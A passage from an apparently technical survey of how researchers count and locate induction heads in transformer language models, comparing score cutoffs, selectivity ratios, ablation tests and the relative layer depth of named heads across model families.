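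These choices are reasonable when the aim is to switch heads off and compare the damage with that from switching off an equal number of random heads. But a reader who took the size of such a set as a finding about the model would conclude that the 8-billion-parameter Llama models have anywhere from 31 to 300 induction heads.

### Counts from 2026

The newest count of induction heads in a Llama model comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). The paper identifies ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion and so help the model agree with a wrong answer. An induction head could produce the same effect just by copying the user's answer. To rule this out, the study scored all 1,024 heads for both prefix matching and copying.

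The prefix-matching score is averaged over 30 sequences, each made of a start marker, 50 random tokens, and then those 50 tokens again. The copying test, unlike the original one, uses the same repeated sequences. At each position in the second copy, it measures the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token and compares it, in standard deviations, with the head's effect on 512 random tokens that don't appear in the sequence. A head counts as an induction head if it is above the 95th percentile on both scores. Seven heads qualify, and none of the ten opinion heads is among them.

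Seven is much lower than the 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, but the two counts measure different things. The seven heads are those above the 95th percentile on both the prefix-matching and copying scores. Only about 51 of the 1,024 heads can be above that cutoff on each score, so the count can't exceed 51. If the two scores were unrelated, about 2.6 heads would pass both cutoffs by chance (5% of 5% of 1,024). Seven is more than that, but about 44 of the 51 best prefix-matching heads still aren't among the 51 best copiers, perhaps partly because this copying test, like the original, misses heads that work through later layers.

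A partial list exists for Gemma, Google's family of open models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scored all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B. Its main ranking orders heads by how far their behaviour deviates from a prediction based on averages, and four of the top fifteen are induction heads. Head 0 in layer 15 has the highest induction score in the model, 0.94, and the other three are in layers 4, 17 and 22. These four are just under 2% of all heads, but there may be others outside the top fifteen, because the ranking correlates only moderately with the induction score (rank correlation 0.45). According to the paper, nobody has catalogued Gemma's circuits, so there is no independent list to check against.

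The same paper shows why surveys need repeated sequences. The strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B does little that is unusual until something repeats, so it ranks 203rd of the model's 208 heads for deviation when measured one token at a time on ordinary text.

The other counts from 2026 use selectivity, a head's attention to the target divided by a baseline for attention to other positions. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M and 4 in OLMoE, two of the five small models it covers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The table lists these counts with the two for Llama.

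| Model | Total heads | Rule | Induction heads | Share of heads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | Prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more | About 31 | 3% | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | Top 5% on both prefix matching and copying | 7 | 0.7% | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | Selectivity | 3 to 6 | 2.1% to 4.2% | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
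| Pythia-410M | 384 | Selectivity | 11 | 2.9% | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | Selectivity | 3 | 2.3% | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMo-1B | 256 | Selectivity | 3 | 1.2% | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |
| OLMoE | 256 | Selectivity | 4 | 1.6% | *Spectral Probe-Circuits* |

The 2% that Yin and Steinhardt chose is close to these shares. Their rule selects 3 heads in Pythia-1B, the same number as the selectivity count, and 8 in Pythia-410M, where the count is 11. Their sets are probably about the right size for these two models, but the 2% rule would include too many heads in OLMo-1B and leave out about a third of those above 0.3 in Llama-3-8B.

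Even the selectivity counts vary between papers. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) follows Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE through training and counts heads that attend to the induction target at least 50 times as much as the baseline. In all three, the number of induction heads reaches its final range of 3 to 6 within the first 6 to 25 billion tokens, out of training totals of 300 billion to 5 trillion, and then stays level or falls slightly. Pythia-1B and OLMoE both reach at least five heads during training, compared with the 3 and 4 in the table. A slight fall late in training or a different threshold could account for the difference. The individual heads also change after the count settles, so a list of heads from one checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

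### The shape of the scores

In surveys that describe the scores of all heads, a few heads usually score near 1, some score in the middle and a large majority score near 0. In Llama-3-8B, about 993 of the 1,024 heads score below 0.3, while the best reach 0.98. The same pattern appears in OPT-66B, where a small subset of heads score high, and in the long tail of low scores that led Yin and Steinhardt to use a fixed share of heads.

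Heads with intermediate scores are the hardest to classify, partly because the score is an average over positions. A head scores 0.5 if it puts half of its attention on the target at every token, or if it puts all of its attention there for half of the tokens and none for the rest. The first head may be weak at induction in general, while the second may be a strong induction head for certain kinds of token. Both appear in the same colour on a heatmap, and a count includes both or neither.

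Olsson and colleagues don't explain why this split is sharper in their small models than in their full-scale ones. One possible reason is that the full-scale models have up to 1,600 heads, compared with at most 72 in the small models, so they have room for more heads that do some induction alongside other work.

The nearly uniform scores that Bajaj and colleagues report don't fit this pattern. Even if 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.98 and the rest just under 0.3, the mean would be only 0.32, below their 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. Given the doubts about their formula, their averages are poor evidence about the shape of the distribution.

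### Model families without a count

None of these surveys appears to give a total number of induction heads, at any stated score cutoff, for a model in the OPT, GPT-Neo, InternLM2, Mistral, Qwen or Gemma families. There are heatmaps for OPT-66B and InternLM2-20B, and Lieberum's interactive page and one named head for GPT-Neo. Bajaj and colleagues give heatmaps and average scores for Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores vary most from head to head in Gemma-2-9B, where the base version has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.14. For Gemma-2-2B, the surveys name four heads.

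Coverage is uneven even within families that have counts. The selectivity count for GPT-2 covers only the smallest size. The source labels this model with the name of Andrej Karpathy, who published code for reproducing GPT-2, so it may be a retrained copy and not OpenAI's original. GPT-2 medium, large and XL, Llama-2-7B and the Pythia models above 1 billion parameters have only heatmaps or a fixed top share of heads. Llama-3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMoE all came out in 2024, so even the surveys from 2026 describe models that were then about two years old.

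## How much does the count depend on the cutoff?

The cutoff can change a model's count more than tenfold. In Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads, the same test finds 3, 6, 11 or 33 induction heads, depending on the score required. Researchers set the cutoff with one of three rules. Some count every head above a fixed score, usually 0.3. Some take a fixed share of the heads, such as the top 2%. Others calculate each head's selectivity, which is its attention to the target divided by a baseline, and count the heads that reach a minimum.

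### Fixed scores and fixed shares

The number of heads that pass a fixed cutoff varies by model and can be zero. It also depends on the input, because longer blocks tend to lower the scores. A head whose match value (the input to the softmax) is 5 higher for the target than for every other token scores about 0.67 on two copies of a 50-token block, but below 0.3 once the block reaches about 240 tokens. A survey that used longer blocks and a cutoff of 0.3 would therefore miss it. Likewise, the finding that 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B reach 0.3 applies to 50-token blocks.

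A fixed share avoids this problem, because lengthening the block lowers most scores together and the ranking may hardly change. But the number of heads it selects depends only on the model's total, which is 144 in GPT-2 small and 1,200 in GPT-2 XL:

| Share of heads | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1 | 12 |
| Top 2% | 3 | 24 |
| Top 3% | 4 | 36 |

If the rule counts a fixed share of each model's heads as induction heads, GPT-2 XL will have about eight times as many as GPT-2 small, because it has about eight times as many heads in total. A plot of these counts against model size would show induction heads as a constant fraction of all heads, but only because the rule fixes that fraction. The lowest score that counts could still differ between the two models. If it were 0.8 in GPT-2 XL and 0.2 in GPT-2 small, the rule would be too strict for GPT-2 XL and too loose for GPT-2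 small, and the counts wouldn't show this.

### Selectivity and the planted pair

The most detailed study of cutoffs is by Yongzhong Xu, who wrote *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and two companion papers, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* and *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu finds induction heads the same way in all three papers, so their counts don't independently confirm one another.

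Each of Xu's 2,000 test sequences is 256 tokens long and contains filler, a pair of random tokens A B, more filler, and then A again. Xu measures each head's attention at the second A, where an induction head should attend to B. Each sequence therefore gives one measurement per head, whereas a repeated block of 50 tokens gives 49.

At that position, Xu measures six attention patterns: induction, previous-token, duplicate-token, first-token (attention sink), "self" (attention to the current token) and "local" (average attention to the tokens two to five positions back).

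A head's selectivity for a pattern is its attention to the target positions divided by a baseline. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives the baseline as 1/(T−k), where T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. For induction, T is 256 and k is 1, so the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is the weight each position would get if attention were spread evenly.

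Xu labels a head by its strongest pattern if its selectivity for that pattern is at least 30×. To count as part of the induction circuit, a head needs an induction selectivity of at least 50×. The cutoff for the previous-token circuit is 100×, because selectivity ratios for that pattern are much higher.

### Which baseline the ratios use

The published figures can't have been computed with the stated baseline of 1/255. With that baseline, the highest possible selectivity is 255, for a head that puts all its attention on the target. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports an induction selectivity of 681× in GPT-2 small, a first-token selectivity of 287× in Pythia-410M, and a previous-token selectivity of about 98 million in Pythia-1B.

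The code probably divides by the average attention that the same head pays to other positions. For a 51-million-parameter model, Xu prints this measured average for each head, 0.003 or 0.004, and computes the ratios from it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also mentions that Pythia-1B's early checkpoints needed 32-bit arithmetic because the baseline values were too small for the 16-bit format. A constant 1/255 fits into 16 bits, so that baseline must have been measured. This is an inference from the papers, which the published code could confirm or rule out.

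The ratio has no upper limit when the baseline is measured, because the denominator shrinks as a head concentrates its attention on the target. If the baseline is the average attention over every position except the target, a head that puts 73% of its attention on the target has a ratio of 681×.

A measured baseline also makes the ratio less sensitive to input length. The head with a match value 5 higher for the target would have a selectivity of e⁵, or about 148×, at any length. With the constant baseline, it would score 59× on 100 tokens, 94× on 256 tokens and 129× on 1,000 tokens. If Xu used the measured baseline, this is an advantage over the 0.3 rule, although actual heads may also change their preference with distance.

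It remains unclear whether the average includes the first token, and for many heads this matters more than anything else about the baseline. Consider the attention a head must pay to the target to reach 50×:

- With the constant baseline, it needs 0.20.
- With an average over all other positions, it needs 0.16.
- With an average that leaves out the first token, a head that puts 60% of its attention there needs only 0.07.

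In the third case, the head reaches 50× while putting less than a tenth of its attention on the induction target. Such heads could be common, since more than half of the heads in Xu's three one-billion-parameter models get the first-token label.

### Moving the cutoff from 100× to 2×

Xu varied the induction cutoff in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE. The table combines the counts from the papers, with a range or a minimum where they name some qualifying heads without giving a total. The attention column is based on an assumed average over all other positions.

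| Cutoff | Attention needed | Pythia-1B (128 heads) | OLMo-1B (256 heads) | OLMoE (256 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 0.28 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 50× | 0.16 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 30× | 0.11 | 6 | 3 or more | 4 |
| 10× | 0.04 | 11 | 3 or more | 4 or more |
| Noise floor (about 2× or lower) | Under 0.01 | 33 | 12 | 70 |

A count is trustworthy if it stays the same over a wide range of cutoffs, because that means few heads have scores in that range. OLMoE comes closest to this, with the same four heads at 30× and 50×. Xu describes this plateau as reaching 100×, but only three heads pass that cutoff in the sweep. The range from 30× to 50× is also narrow in terms of attention, from about 0.11 to 0.16.

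In Pythia-1B, the count rises without a plateau as the cutoff falls, from three heads at 50× to six at 30× and nearly twice that at 10×. Xu concludes that the model's full induction circuit has six heads, but lists three when comparing models because the comparison uses 50× throughout. In OLMo-1B, the third most selective head scores 56×, so a cutoff of 60× would have left only two heads.

The ranking of the models also changes with the cutoff. At 50×, Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B have three induction heads each. At the noise floor, Pythia-1B has 33 and OLMo-1B has 12, even though OLMo-1B has twice as many heads in total. A claim that one model has more induction heads than another therefore needs to hold at several cutoffs.

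Some heads also cross the cutoff during training. With the same 50× cutoff, Pythia-1B has at least five induction heads early in training and three at the end. Head 7 in layer 5, one of the strongest early heads, fell from 164× to about 50×, so close to the cutoff that a slightly different test batch could change whether it is counted.

### Setting the cutoff by ablation

The 50× cutoff comes from an ablation experiment on Pythia-410M. The unmodified model predicted B correctly in 3.7% of the sequences. Xu then replaced the output of selected heads with zero:

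| Heads removed | Number | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% |
| An earlier, smaller selection | 3 | 0.85% |
| Selectivity of at least 100× | 8 | 0.10% |
| Selectivity of at least 50× | 11 | 0.0% |

Xu chose 50× because removing every head above it eliminated the behaviour. He applied this cutoff to the three larger models without recalibrating it, and later checked it with the sweep. In Pythia-1B, removing the 3 heads above 50× reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, removing 6 reduced it to 0.05%, and removing 11 reduced it to zero. In OLMo-1B, removing the two heads above 100× reduced accuracy from 1.00% to 0.05%, and lower cutoffs brought no further drop. In OLMoE, removing the four heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero.

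This method ties the cutoff to the model's behavior, unlike a fixed score or a fixed share, but these models hardly perform the task even before any heads are removed. With 2,000 sequences, 4.05% is 81 correct predictions and 1.00% is 20. In Pythia-1B, removing three heads leaves 5 correct predictions and removing six leaves 1, and the last five heads account for a single sequence. In OLMo-1B, removing two heads eliminates 19 of the 20 correct predictions, so removing any other head that contributes to induction can have almost no further effect. The result therefore doesn't prove that OLMo-1B does all its induction with two heads.

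The low accuracy probably comes from the design of the sequences. A single repeated token in 256 gives the model little evidence that the text will repeat. The tokens before the two A's also differ, so they don't help heads that match several preceding tokens. Models do far better when a whole random block repeats, which is the setting where induction heads matter most. An ablation in that setting would have more to measure and might support a different cutoff.

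Ablation also can't separate induction heads from the heads they depend on. When Xu removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads, accuracy fell to zero in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE. Ablation shows only that the selected heads are needed, so identifying them as induction heads depends on the selectivity test.

### How much the random controls vary

Removing any heads from a model can disrupt it, so Xu compares each ablation with a matched-random control, which removes the same number of heads from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the circuit. In Pythia-1B, removing three random heads left accuracy at 4.40%, close to the original 4.05%. In OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 1.00% to 2.20%. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 1.30%, so four random heads caused nearly three-quarters of the damage that the four induction heads did. Xu attributes this to other heads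 in those layers that also contribute to induction, which would mean the count of four is too low.

These controls used one random draw per model. To test how much the draw matters, Xu took the wider set of heads above 10× and repeated its control with eight more draws:

| Model | Accuracy before ablation | Original draw | Mean of eight further draws | Range of the eight draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
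| Pythia-1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo-1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

Removing 11 randomly chosen heads from Pythia-1B can raise its accuracy ninefold or cut it by more than four-fifths. Xu ran three further experiments to find out why but couldn't identify a consistent cause. One possibility is that some heads in these layers normally suppress the copied token, and removing them by chance lifts that suppression. Removing the 11 heads above 10× reduced accuracy to zero, lower than any of the nine random draws, so they seem to matter more than a random set. But an ablation result for Pythia-1B that uses only one control draw is weak evidence about where to put the cutoff.

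*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* has a better comparison, with four to eight random draws per ablation. Xu found that removing the final three-head circuit of Pythia-1B caused a drop of 3.8 percentage points, 2.9 standard deviations from the average for the random sets. This is evidence that the three heads matter as a group, although a standard deviation from so few draws is uncertain.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also lists the original control values (4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%) as the controls for removing the previous-token heads. Those ablations removed eight or nine heads, many from different layers, so they should have had their own controls. One of the two comparisons probably reuses the other's figures.

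### Setting the cutoff against random targets

A second way to choose a cutoff is to estimate the selectivity a head would reach by chance. For each model, Xu computed the same ratio 500 times with a randomly chosen position in place of the real target, and used the 99th percentile of this null distribution as a noise floor. In Pythia-1B, the floor was 1.98× at the end of training and between 1.45× and 2.08× at the five checkpoints tested, so one value works throughout training.

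By this standard, 33 of Pythia-1B's 128 heads attend to the induction target more than noise would explain. If all 128 attended at random, only one or two would exceed the 99th percentile, so most of the 33 do have some preference for the target, but it can be very weak. A head with a selectivity of 2× puts less than 1% of its attention on the target, which is enough to detect a preference but too little for the head to do much to copy B. Xu therefore recommends 2× only as a first filter, to reduce the number of heads that need closer testing, and uses 50× to decide which heads belong to the circuit.

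The maximum of the null distribution would be a much worse cutoff. It ranged from 7× to 767× across the five checkpoints, and at three of them it exceeded the selectivity of every real induction head. With that cutoff, Pythia-1B would have no induction heads at the end of training. Xu attributes these extremes to heads that concentrate their attention on one position, which the random draw occasionally picks as the target.

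The null distribution leads to a cutoff of about 2× and the ablation to one of about 50×, and the resulting counts differ by a factor of eleven in Pythia-1B and more than seventeen in OLMoE. The counts differ because the null distribution is used to detect any preference for the target, while the ablation is used to find the smallest group of heads that the behaviour requires. Neither method gives a natural boundary between induction heads and other heads.

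### Heads with two roles

Even with a fixed cutoff, the count depends on whether a head may have more than one label. Under Xu's 30× rule, a head gets only the label of its strongest pattern. In a large model, that label is often first-token, because of the attention sink. In the three one-billion-parameter models, 54% to 78% of the heads get that label.

Counting heads only by their strongest label can miss induction heads. Head 14 in layer 11 of Pythia-410M has an induction selectivity of 124×, well above the 50× cutoff, but such a count would leave it out because its first-token selectivity is higher, at 287×. If the baseline is an average over all other positions, the head puts about half of its attention on the first token and a third on the induction target. Removing this head alone halved the model's accuracy on the planted pairs.

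The effect on the total is large. Xu ranked the heads of Pythia-410M by how varied their output is and labelled the top 80, only one of which got the induction label. When he checked all 384 heads for induction selectivity alone, 11 passed 50×. Part of this gap arises because eight of the 11 weren't in the top 30 on the first ranking. The other three were, but only one of them had induction as its strongest label.

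Xu therefore uses the count that ignores other labels for his main results. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, however, screens for heads whose strongest pattern is induction and whose selectivity is at least 50×. Both rules use the same 50× cutoff but can select different heads. The paper also lists two heads from the induction circuits, one in OLMo-1B and one in OLMoE, among the heads that may find the correct name in a sentence with two names. A head can thus pass as an induction head on random tokens and have a different function in ordinary sentences.

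Some heads that induction needs aren't counted at any cutoff. Head 15 in layer 3 of OLMoE is a duplicate-token head, which attends one position too early to be an induction head. Its induction selectivity never exceeds 1×, but in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

### The labels in GPT-2 small

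Researchers have labelled the heads of GPT-2 small more often than those of any other model, but even there the labels depend on who assigned them. For *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu used Karpathy's version, trained on FineWeb (a collection of web text), rather than OpenAI's original. The count for this version ranges from three to six. Xu confirmed three induction heads by removing them one at a time, found five above 50× when testing whether induction heads survived further training on other text, and gives the total as six when comparing the model with Pythia-410M. These heads are in layers 7 and 8, and their positions can't be carried over to OpenAI's model, which has different weights.

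Many papers on the original GPT-2 small start from the labels in a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who labelled heads by their part in completing sentences with two names. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) needed labels to study how heads connect through their weights. They recomputed the scores and found many more previous-token heads and induction heads than duplicate-token heads. They therefore took the ten highest-scoring heads for each of the first two patterns and labelled any that the earlier study hadn't labelled.

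This is another top-share rule. It selects ten of the model's 144 heads, about 7%, while the 2% rule would select three. A head that Wang and colleagues had assigned to another role keeps that role even if it is among the ten best induction heads. The number of labelled induction heads therefore depends on the choice of ten and on what Wang and colleagues had looked for in one task.

Repeating a measurement on the same weights can also change a label. Wang and colleagues named three duplicate-token heads, two in layer 0 and one in layer 3. In their replication, Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced one of the layer 0 heads with another from the same layer, because the new head had the highest duplicate-token score in the model. It is therefore worth rescoring the heads before using a published list of GPT-2 small's induction heads, since a single run is enough to check how far each one is from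 the cutoff.

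## In which layers do induction heads sit?

Most of the induction heads that researchers have named individually sit between a quarter and two-thirds of the way through their model. Surveys seem to disagree more widely because they describe the position in different terms, such as the "last" layer, "early-middle" layers or "upper" layers. Putting the findings on one scale removes much of the disagreement, but the induction heads of OPT-66B still appear later than those of other large models.

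### What the surveys report

Olsson and colleagues plotted each head's prefix-matching score against its layer and found that where induction heads form depends on the model's size and design. In their small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In their five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form mostly in the second-to-last layer. In the full-scale series they form proportionally earlier, and in the 24-layer and 40-layer models most are in the first half of the layers.

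Lieberum replicated the work on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers on. Yin and Steinhardt plotted the layers of the top 2% of heads in each of their twelve models and found that induction heads generally sit in early-middle layers. Function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task in a prompt, sit slightly deeper.

Bansal and colleagues published two heatmaps for OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads (4,608 in total). The heads with high prefix-matching scores are in layer 31 or later. More heads have high copying scores, and the vast majority of those are in layer 41 or later. Bansal and colleagues call both regions the "upper layers".

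Nanda's mosaic shows roughly where the bright cells are in about 40 models, but the text beside it gives no layer numbers.

### The findings on one scale

Relative depth makes these descriptions comparable. It is a head's layer index, counted from 0, divided by the model's number of layers, so the first layer is at 0 and the last is just below 1. Bansal and colleagues count layers from 1, so their layer 31 has index 30 and a relative depth of 30/64, or 0.47.

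| Models | Description | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic attention-only, 2 to 6 layers | Last layer | 0.50 (2 layers) to 0.83 (6 layers) |
| Anthropic with MLPs, 5 and 6 layers | Mostly second-to-last layer | 0.60 and 0.67 |
| Anthropic full-scale, 24 and 40 layers | Most heads before halfway | Below 0.50 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-Neo | Mostly from mid-depth on | No figure given |
| Seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, Llama-2-7B | Early-middle layers | No figure given |
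| OPT-66B, prefix matching | Layer 31 and later | 0.47 and above |
| OPT-66B, copying | Mostly layer 41 and later | 0.63 and above |

Relative depth is coarse for small models. In a two-layer model, the last layer is at 0.50, so "last" and "halfway" are the same. In a six-layer model, moving by one layer changes the relative depth by 0.17, which is almost seven layers in a 40-layer model. Whether induction heads sit in the last or second-to-last layer of a small model is therefore weak evidence about where they sit in larger ones.

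"Upper" is also misleading for OPT-66B, since the region begins slightly before the middle of the model. Lieberum's "mid-depth" and Yin and Steinhardt's "early-middle" may describe almost the same region, because the two heads Lieberum names are at relative depths of 0.44 and 0.38.

The difference between OPT-66B and the Anthropic models is real, however. In the 40-layer Anthropic model, most induction heads are at a relative depth below 0.50, while in OPT-66B the high prefix-matching scores start at 0.47. Only two OPT-66B layers in that range, at 0.47 and 0.48, are below 0.50. The two models could match only if those two layers held more than half of OPT-66B's induction heads. If the heads were spread evenly from layer 31 to layer 64, their average relative depth would be 0.73.

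Some of OPT-66B's induction heads are probably near the start of that range. Bansal and colleagues found that the heads that matter most for their 14 language tasks cluster in "intermediate" layers and overlap with the induction heads. They judged this overlap partly by comparing heatmaps and don't say which layers count as intermediate. Heads that score high on both prefix matching and copying could also sit later than those that score high on prefix matching alone, because copying scores rise in later layers, but the description of the heatmaps doesn't give their layers.

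### Named heads

The most precise evidence comes from heads identified by layer and index. In the table, L21H20 means head 20 in layer 21, both counted from 0. The GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo heads come from Lieberum, and the others from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, where Xu chose most of them by selectivity.

| Model | Layers | Induction heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | L21H20 | 0.44 |
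| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 32 | L12H0 | 0.38 |
| GPT-2 small (Karpathy's version) | 12 | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 0.58, then 0.67 for four heads |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | L5H0, L8H2 | 0.42, 0.67 |
| Pythia-410M (3 of 11 heads) | 24 | L7H1, L8H6, L11H14 | 0.29, 0.33, 0.46 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | L4H4, L7H0, L7H1 | 0.25, 0.44, 0.44 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | L2H11, L4H12, L12H8 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.75 |
| OLMoE | 16 | L5H10, L7H0, L9H8, L12H14 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.56, 0.75 |

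GPT-Neo-2.7B has 32 layers according to EleutherAI's released configuration, since Lieberum doesn't give the number. For OLMo-1B and OLMoE, Xu gives only the total number of heads, 256 each. Both models must have 16 layers of 16 heads, because the named heads show that each has at least 13 layers and at least 13 heads per layer, and no other division of 256 fits.

Of the 22 heads in the table, 19 are at a relative depth between 0.25 and 0.67, and none is beyond 0.75. Thirteen are in the first half of their model and nine in the second. The heads aren't a random sample, because Lieberum gives only examples and the Pythia-410M row leaves out eight heads. Most of the models are also small, since only GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B have more than 24 layers.

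Induction heads are spread more widely in other models. The four named induction heads of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, are at relative depths of 0.15, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.85. By contrast, all the detected induction heads of one model with latent attention are in a single layer.

The named heads in the Pythia models are in layers 4 to 11, whether the model has 12, 16 or 24 layers. If induction heads tend to form a fixed number of layers from the start, that could explain why Olsson and colleagues found them relatively earlier in the deeper models of their full-scale series. But this can't be a general rule, because the head in GPT-2 XL is in layer 21 and those in OPT-66B start at index 30.

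### The average layer and the best head

Two surveys of the same model can also place induction heads in different layers because they report different statistics. Yin and Steinhardt plot the average layer of the top 2% of heads, while Lieberum gives the positions of individual heads that stand out. Bansal and colleagues describe where high scores begin, and Olsson and colleagues describe where most of the heads are.

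OLMo-1B shows how much these statistics can differ. Its two most selective induction heads are in layers 2 and 4, and both exceed 100×. The third, in layer 12, passes 50× but not 100×. The average of the three is layer 6, a relative depth of 0.38, where the model has no induction head. Pythia-1B has the same average, although its heads are in layers 4, 7 and 7.

OLMoE's induction heads begin at a relative depth of 0.31, average 0.52, and reach 0.75. They could accurately be described as starting early or as sitting in the middle, depending on whether the description is based on the shallowest head or the average.

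The average depth of induction heads also depends on the cutoff. In Pythia-70M the top 2% is a single head, so its depth is the average. In GPT-2 XL the top 2% is 24 heads, and the best one, L21H20, may be far from their average depth. A looser cutoff, such as the top 10%, would probably move the average deeper because it would include some function-vector heads, which sit in deeper layers and also tend to score fairly high on induction.

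### The earliest possible layer

An induction head needs a head in an earlier layer to bring the preceding token's identity into its keys. MLPs can't do this, because they process each position separately. An ordinary induction head can therefore appear no earlier than layer 1, after a previous-token head in layer 0.

Scherlis found this arrangement in two-layer models. GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic mechanism has the same limit because it also needs an earlier head. The smeared-key models don't have this limit because their design supplies the preceding token's key directly.

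The minimum of layer 1 barely constrains where induction heads sit in a large model. Layer 1 is at relative depth 0.50 in a two-layer model, but at 0.06 in a 16-layer model and below 0.02 in OPT-66B. The earliest induction head in the table, L2H11 in OLMo-1B, is one layer above the minimum. In Karpathy's GPT-2, the first induction head is in layer 7, even though layer 1 contains two previous-token heads.

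The position of the previous-token heads may still matter. Xu lists the four strongest previous-token heads in each of three models, which can be set beside the induction heads:

| Model | Layers of the four strongest previous-token heads | Layers of the induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1, 3, 3, 6 | 4, 7, 7 |
| OLMo-1B | 0, 0, 1, 11 | 2, 4, 12 |
| OLMoE | 0, 6, 8, 8 | 5, 7, 9, 12 |

Seven of the ten induction heads are in the layer right after one of these previous-token heads. If the positions were unrelated, about two would be there, because the listed previous-token heads cover three layers in each model and an induction head could be in any of 15. In Karpathy's GPT-2, the strongest previous-token head is in layer 6 and the first induction head is in layer 7. In Pythia-160M, the corresponding layers are 3 and 5.

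This suggests that induction heads tend to sit in layers soon after a strong previous-token head, but that is a conjecture. The pattern comes from a few models, the list omits about half of each model's previous-token heads, and Xu didn't test which induction head reads from which previous-token head. His group ablations show only that induction depends on the previous-token heads collectively.

Xu removed some heads one at a time from Karpathy's GPT-2, whose accuracy on the planted pairs was 16.1% with every head in place. Removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but removing any one of three previous-token heads, two in layer 1 and one in layer 6, lowered it by at most 1 point. Several previous-token heads may therefore supply the same information. Those three did not include L6H9, the model's strongest previous-token head, so the test doesn't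 show whether the induction heads in layers 7 and 8 depend mainly on it.

Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't explain why some strong previous-token heads form as late as layer 11.

### Explanations for the later layers

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in large models match several preceding tokens, or abstract features that earlier layers have computed, not just one token. Computing such features may take several layers, so a head that depends on them would have to come later. This is a hypothesis, because Olsson and colleagues couldn't fully reverse-engineer heads in large models with MLPs.

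The paper's own examples don't clearly support a link between abstraction and depth. In the 40-layer model, the head that copies text literally is in layer 21 (relative depth 0.53), while the head that matches words across three languages is much earlier, in layer 7 (0.18). A third head matches patterns such as a month followed by an animal. The paper's table places it in layer 8 (0.20), but its text places it in layer 26 (0.65). If layer 8 is correct, both abstract heads come well before the literal one. Three hand-picked heads are too few to settle whether abstraction and depth are linked, but they show that an early head can have an abstract role.

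One reason for a head to sit early may be that later layers can process its output. Olsson and colleagues make this guess about the translating head, which often attends to the right word without directly raising the logit of the correct prediction. It may also help explain the gap between prefix matching and copying in OPT-66B. The copying score measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. A head close to the output has few later layers to turn its output into a prediction, so it may have to act on the logits directly. Early heads could copy as much through later layers and still score low. If so, the copying heatmap would exaggerate how late the copying happens, but the two heatmaps are not enough to confirm this.

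The same reasoning might explain the small models. In an attention-only model, the last layer can read from every earlier previous-token head and write straight to the logits. In a model with MLPs, an induction head one layer earlier leaves another layer to refine its output. This is also conjecture, since Olsson and colleagues describe the shift from the last to the second-to-last layer but don't explain it.

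Yin and Steinhardt offer a training-based explanation for the deeper heads. In the Pythia models, many heads that become function-vector heads first have high induction scores, which then decline. Function-vector heads sit slightly deeper than induction heads, so some of the induction scores in later layers could be left over from this earlier stage. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the deeper position reflects more abstract computation. They also consider whether these heads perform induction and another function at once.

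### Chance and the starting point

Part of the spread may come from the random starting weights. Xu trained an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters six times, changing only the random seed. The training data mixed simple children's stories with sequences that include a secret code and a later prompt for it. For each run, he picked the heads whose output became much more varied as the model learned to retrieve the code. These heads were all in layer 0 in one run and in layers 5 to 7 (relative depths of 0.63 to 0.88) in the other five.

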